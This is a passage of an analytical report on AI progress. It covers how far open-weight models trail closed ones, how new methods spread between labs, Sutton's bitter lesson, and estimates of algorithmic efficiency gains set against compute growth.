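To judge significance, Epoch AI refits the index on many random resamples of the benchmark scores. The open-weight model counts as level with an older leader if it beats that leader in at least 5% of the resamples. This rule is generous, and when Epoch AI instead required a higher score outright, the average gap for 2026 grew from four months to six.

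For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, with a score of 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025, with 153.5, so the lag under the stricter rule was 153 days, or five months. Because the two models' error ranges overlap, Kimi K2.6 may count as matching Gemini 3 Pro under the generous rule, and the lag would then be measured from the release of a later, stronger model.

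Switching rules changes the estimate by two months, so the rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is widening. The average gap in 2026 was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year, which fits the stricter rule better.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, and the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks models can complete and puts the lag at about 4.4 months.

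The lag is longer on tests whose questions are not public. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models in April 2026, whereas DeepSeek's own figures implied about two. On the public GPQA test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 91%. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek scored 44% and Claude 60%. CAISI has an interest in the comparison, but it chose its tests before it saw the results.

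Artificial Analysis (2026) found something similar when it rebuilt its main index so that 60% of it relied on private questions or answers. The gap between the best open-weight and closed models widened from 3 points to 12. Developers of open-weight models may tune them harder for public benchmarks, which would inflate their public scores.

The lag also varies by subject. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack computer systems. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months in these skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Mantell and Stewart estimate a lag of six to seven months for similar skills in October 2026.

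None of these figures include models that companies keep to themselves, including some of their strongest, which they hold back for safety or commercial reasons. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public on 13 October, so even a released model can exist two weeks before its public release date. The real gap between closed and open-weight developers is therefore probably wider than the published figures. The same applies to Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

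### How knowledge of a method spreads

Published papers and code are the most direct way for other researchers to catch up. DDIM appeared only four months after DDPM, partly because Song, Meng and Ermon could test it on DDPM's trained network instead of training their own. Researchers who read a paper still need to run experiments, though. Epoch AI points out that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could simply copy other companies' methods.

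Researchers who change employer take their knowledge with them. Jonathan Ho, who co-wrote the DDPM paper at Berkeley, was at Google when he and Salimans introduced progressive distillation. Stefano Ermon, a co-inventor of DDIM at Stanford, went on to co-found Inception, which makes Mercury. These moves tend to favour richer companies over poorer ones. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Some researchers move the other way, for example from OpenAI to the smaller French company Mistral AI.

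A rough idea of how a system works can be enough to rebuild much of it. In late 2020, Google DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins far better than earlier systems, but it didn't publish the full method until 15 July 2021. An academic team started with only an outline of the method. They knew that AlphaFold 2 compared a protein's sequence with those of related proteins, used attention, and produced the shape with a component that treated a rotated molecule as the same molecule. They didn't know the exact network design, loss functions or training techniques.

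Their system, RoseTTAFold, came out on the same day as the AlphaFold 2 paper. On proteins from the field's main competition, it averaged 80.3% on a measure of how closely the predicted shape matches the real one, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. They trained it for four weeks on 64 V100 GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that this took about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, against 3 × 10^21 for AlphaFold 2. Working from an outline, they had reached most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy in seven months with less than half the compute. The roughly ten-point gap could have come from the details DeepMind held back, from AlphaFold 2's extra compute, or from both.

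Reasoning models spread in much the same way after o1 showed that long reasoning worked. Anson Ho of Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic rebuilt the method within about two weeks of the announcement. Even if that is true, OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its real head start was longer.

A developer can also learn from a rival's outputs, as the dispute over Claude and the Chinese laboratories shows. Some researchers try to trace this by finding words and phrases that one model uses unusually often and looking for them in other models. The resulting family tree suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on text from OpenAI's models to text from Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how strong this evidence is, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

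None of the five leads ended because of better hardware alone. NeRF was about 900 times too slow for video, and at the rate Epoch AI measured for 2023 to 2025, performance per dollar would have risen only about fourfold in the 41 months between NeRF and splatting. A larger budget would not have closed the gap either. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of new AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A group whose compute grew that fast would have about 23 times as much after 41 months. Hardware did help new methods such as Plenoxels, and Cerebras's chips removed much of the reason for using text diffusion.

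### Why some leads lasted longer

Secrecy doesn't explain well why some leads lasted longer than others. Rivals matched o1 within four months, although OpenAI hid the model's reasoning and published no recipe, while others took a little longer to get a comparable result from NeRF's published method. GPT-4's design was also secret, and its lead lasted nearly a year. Publishing a method may even lengthen its lead over other methods, because outsiders improve it. Liu and colleagues, not splatting's inventors, took splatting past the best radiance field on quality.

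The need for compute better explains GPT-4's lead. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Four months after its release, Meta released the open-weight Llama 2 70B, which was trained with 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, one twenty-sixth as much. Llama 2 has 113 points on the index, 13 fewer than GPT-4. Rivals needed time to assemble enough chips for a model of GPT-4's size.

That barrier fell as methods improved. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scored about 146 with roughly a fifth of GPT-4's compute. But compute can't explain NeRF's long lead. Fitting one scene took at most about 10^18 FLOP, which was within reach of many university groups, yet nobody found a faster approach of similar quality for 41 months.

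How long a lead lasted seems to depend more on the size of the gain than on whether it came in training or inference. Splatting and text diffusion both gained most at inference. Splatting rendered hundreds of times as fast as the best radiance field, and no other method has come near that speed at similar quality. Text diffusion's gain is only severalfold, so speculative decoding or a different chip could match it. Image diffusion beat GANs on quality but was far slower, and a GAN soon retook the ImageNet lead. Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, but no kind of model that uses less has caught up with them.

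## Would more compute have brought the same gains?

With enough compute, older methods would probably have matched some of these gains, but years later and at far higher cost. They did not match others at any compute budget that anyone tested. For language models the question has no clear answer, because the most valuable new methods helped more when developers had more compute.

### The bitter lesson

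Sutton (2019) concluded in *The Bitter Lesson*, from 70 years of AI research, that general methods which exploit growing compute beat methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. Researchers tend to plan as if their compute will stay fixed, in which case building in expert knowledge is almost the only way to improve a system. But compute gets cheaper so fast that, in slightly more time than a research project takes, a simpler method using much more of it performs better.

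The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while most researchers had tried to encode what people understand about the game. Search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, when programs combined it with learning from games against themselves. In the 1970s, statistical speech recognisers beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn their own features replaced hand-designed ones such as edge detectors.

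Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving however much compute they get. Built-in knowledge helps at first, then stops helping and can even hold back progress. New methods still matter in this account, because someone has to find a way to use the compute. In speech recognition, Sutton writes, compute became available "and a means was found to put it to good use".

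### How well the lesson fits images, scenes and distillation

Diffusion models learn from examples, with no built-in rules about what pictures look like, and they kept improving with more compute, whereas GANs became unstable. Diffusion doesn't have this advantage in text, where masked diffusion models and autoregressive models improved with compute at nearly the same rate. Extra compute would therefore not have closed the gap in training efficiency between them.

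Distillation is also a general learning method, but it depends on scale at one remove, through the compute that went into the teacher.

Gaussian splatting looks like an exception to Sutton's argument. It replaced a neural network with a list of ellipsoids, and it relies on hand-written rules for cloning and splitting them. It won on a single GPU, where Sutton expects built-in structure to do well. But the position, shape and colour of every Gaussian are still learned from the photographs, so the method doesn't rely purely on human knowledge. NeRF also had geometry built into its rendering formula.

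Since 2024, some researchers have dropped the geometry. *LVSM* (2024) presented transformers that produce a new view directly from a few photographs with known camera positions, without a rendering formula or any predefined 3D structure. They beat earlier methods on several datasets of objects and scenes. *Embodied Spatial Intelligence* (2025) cites VGGT, the transformer that estimates cameras and shapes from ordinary photographs, as an instance of the bitter lesson. Given enough 3D data, a nearly standard transformer learned much of what researchers had thought they had to build in.

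Research on scaling laws for these models also shows how easily a comparison can go wrong. In *Scaling View Synthesis Transformers*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2026) studied designs that process the photographs once with an encoder and then draw each view with a decoder. Earlier researchers had found these designs worse than those with a decoder alone, a result Kim and Ryu's group traced to poor design choices and comparisons at unequal training compute. Although scaling had become the main way to improve such models, their own encoder-decoder model beat the previous best results with substantially less training compute, and it scaled as well as the decoder-only design.

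In mid-2026, fitting one scene at a time still gave better results on densely photographed scenes, the task that made splatting famous. The lesson has therefore held for sparse photographs but not yet for dense ones.

### Compute against algorithms in language models

Ho and colleagues collected more than 200 published and new test results for language models from 2012 to 2023, and fitted a scaling law in which algorithms improve steadily over time:

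L = A/(N·e^(α′t))^α + B/(D·e^(β′t))^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years. The other letters are fitted constants. If β′ is 0.45, a token has the same effect as 1.57 tokens did a year earlier. The estimated compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

If that trend held from 2014 to 2023, better algorithms had the same effect as using about 22,000 times as much compute. Over the same years, the compute that developers used grew about a million-fold. Multiplied together, these give a 22-billion-fold gain, and growth in compute accounts for nearly 60% of it on a logarithmic scale.

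Another calculation gave compute a larger share. Ho and colleagues used Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Larger models and more data explained 60% to 95% of the improvement, depending on which two models they compared. Scaling accounted for about 93% of the improvement from an early transformer of 2018 to GPT-3.

No pair of models in their data showed a gain anywhere near 22,000, and the fit makes the doubtful assumption that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers differ, and that they choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If developers with weaker algorithms compensate by using more data, the fit underestimates how useful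 extra data is and attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time.

Controlled experiments that keep the algorithm the same give an exponent of about 0.37 for data, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. This difference means their rate of algorithmic progress could be nine times too high, which would stretch the halving time from 8 months to about six years. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, and Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the models in their data. The rate could also be too low, if the best developers have the most data. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 93% when better developers had less data and 16.5% when they had more.

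### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They removed newer components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two each. Adding other researchers' estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better tokenisation brought the total gain to about 76-fold, roughly 1/290 of Ho and colleagues' figure.

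They found most of the missing gain only by extrapolating to larger budgets. The table gives their estimates at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable 2023 model.

| Change | Compute multiple | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing data and model size | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes that are worth the same at every scale | 2.6 | 12% |
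| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

The first two changes make up 88% of the total, and both are worth more at larger scale. The rebalancing corrected an error in the 2020 scaling laws, which implied that most extra compute should go into bigger models. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that data and parameters should grow in equal proportion. The two rules give nearly the same answer at the small sizes of the original experiments but diverge at larger ones, so the correction was worth little until training runs became very large.

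The figure of 352 is the least certain. Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs with less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate extrapolates their curve by more than five orders of magnitude. They also acknowledge that few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs and that better settings might narrow the gap.

If a new method's advantage grows with compute, there is no single way to divide progress between the method and the compute. Suppose a new method matches the old one run with 10 times the compute at 10^20 FLOP, and with 100 times the compute at 10^23. A developer that moves from the old method at 10^20 FLOP to the new one at 10^23 gets the result the old method would have reached with 10^25, a gain of 100,000 times. Switching the method first gives a factor of 10, and the extra compute then gives 10,000. Adding the compute first gives 1,000, and the method then gives 100. On a logarithmic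 scale, the method accounts for a fifth of the gain in the first order and two fifths in the second. The shares differ because a factor of 10 comes only from combining the new method with the extra compute.

A single discovery can also look like years of steady progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, describes a hypothetical in which developers switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed nothing but the compute until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold with scale in that time, the usual calculation would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms, although the algorithms had not changed since the switch. Gundlach and colleagues show the same effect with a mixture-of-experts transformer. Its compute multiple grows by about 63% a year when they measure it against LSTMs with increasing amounts of compute, but stays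 at two when they measure it against an ordinary transformer.

Small developers therefore gain less from new methods. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain at 10^16 FLOP, less than the 32-fold gain that hardware would bring if it doubled in performance every two years.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it to 20 adds nothing until compute grows too. The paper also offers another explanation for the pattern, that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because growing compute gave them reason to look for them. Under a long-term limit on compute, they might have found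 methods that make better use of small runs, as university groups do to some extent today. Splatting is consistent with this, since it came from researchers who fitted each scene on one GPU.

### Finding a method also takes compute

A compute multiple includes the compute needed to use a method, but not the compute spent finding it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of three companies' research spending on compute went into the final training runs of released models.

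| Company | Research spending on compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The remainder went to experiments at various sizes, synthetic training data and models the companies never released, so only part of it was spent looking for better methods. The shares are rough because Denain and Wu had to guess how efficiently the chips ran and what they cost to rent. Excluding its video models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%.

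These shares allow a rough test of whether searching for better methods is worth the compute. Suppose a company has ten units of compute a year. It could put all ten into one training run with today's method, or put one into the run and nine into experiments that make its method three times as efficient each year. With experiments, the training run is worth 3 units after one year, 9 after two and 27 after three, so it overtakes the ten-unit run in the third year. If methods improve tenfold a year, the two options are equal after one year. The example overstates the value of experiments, because a company also learns from its rivals' papers without doing the research itself.

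Methods whose gains grow with scale are harder to find with little compute. Gundlach and colleagues note that such a method may show only modest gains in small tests, and that some could even do worse in small tests but better at larger scale. Epoch AI observes that transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models came from OpenAI and Google, which both have plenty of compute.

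DDPM, an image method, and NeRF, a scene method, took so little compute to train that a university group could afford to demonstrate their gains. OpenAI and Google later applied larger compute budgets to these methods.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists ways to reduce the compute needed for discovery, such as predicting large runs better from small ones and making experiments more efficient. It also warns that software and compute grew together in the past, so estimates of software progress may include gains that required rising compute.

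### How fast known abilities get cheaper

The best evidence that methods matter is how quickly the compute needed for an existing ability falls. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports that published estimates of this fall range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used Meta's LLaMA models to work out how training compute affects scores on many benchmarks at once, and found that better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of four to eight a year. It assumed that the gain is the same at every scale, because there was too little data to test this.

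Inference has become more efficient too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA falls about 3.2-fold a year after allowing for better hardware. The estimate comes from the prices of a small set of open-weight models over a short period.

| Source | What it measures | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, reconstructed from experiments | 2.1 |
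| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining to a given loss | 2.7 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Inference at a given GPQA score | 3.2 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training to a given benchmark level | 4 to 8 |
| Anson Ho's best guess | All training, including reinforcement learning | 10 (range 2 to 50) |
| Epoch AI | Hardware performance per dollar | 1.3 to 1.5 |

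By every estimate, methods improve faster than hardware, even at the hardware rate of 49% a year that Epoch AI found for 2023 to 2025. The February 2026 essay uses a lower Epoch AI rate, 30% a year, for the seven years after 2019. The estimates for methods aren't independent, and several include things that few people would call a new method. Anson Ho of Epoch AI notes that a tenfold improvement each year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, although the two designs don't look that different. Ho thinks better training data explains much of the improvement.

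According to the February 2026 essay, OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, a small open project called nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. The essay's rough guess is that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better data 8, better learning algorithms 5 and software tuning 2.5.

Distillation also makes the second model to reach a given level of performance much cheaper than the first. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* proposes that distillation is the main reason inference at a fixed quality gets cheaper each year. If so, part of the measured progress depends on someone else having trained a bigger model, and that part would slow if the biggest models stopped growing.

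AI models have sometimes improved without a bigger training run. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI had typically increased training compute about 100-fold with each generation of GPT.

In some cases, the older method also could not match the new one at any compute budget tested. Fast grid methods such as Instant-NGP did not reach the best quality even with more training, but Gaussian splatting later did.

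More GPUs could have matched some of the gains in speed but not others. NeRF calculates every ray separately, so roughly 900 GPUs working in parallel could have rendered its small test images at video rate for one viewer, though at an absurd price. Extra GPUs can't finish a single diffusion image sooner, so they would not have brought the same gain as step distillation.

### The methods people remember

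Radiance fields, diffusion and distillation are famous because they worked, so they are poor evidence of the odds that an untested idea will work. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments are better evidence. Most of the changes they tested gave gains of less than a factor of 1.5, and common learning-rate schedules made almost no difference. Other developers had already adopted all of these changes. Ideas that nobody adopted probably did worse on average, and companies rarely publish their failed experiments.

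Sutton's examples have the same weakness, because chess, Go, speech and vision are all fields in which methods that used more compute won. If he had started with a list of large, expensive projects chosen before anyone knew the results, he might have reached a more moderate conclusion. Disappointing training runs can also go unreported, since companies don't have to release the models.

Selection can also make an old method look worse than it is. Once researchers move to a new method, they stop tuning the old one, and its last published result becomes the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues mention that researchers long thought a simple training algorithm called SGD was much worse for transformers than its successor, Adam, until a later group chose the right settings and found only a very small gap. GANs became competitive again in 2025, when researchers gave them a more stable loss and a modern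 network.
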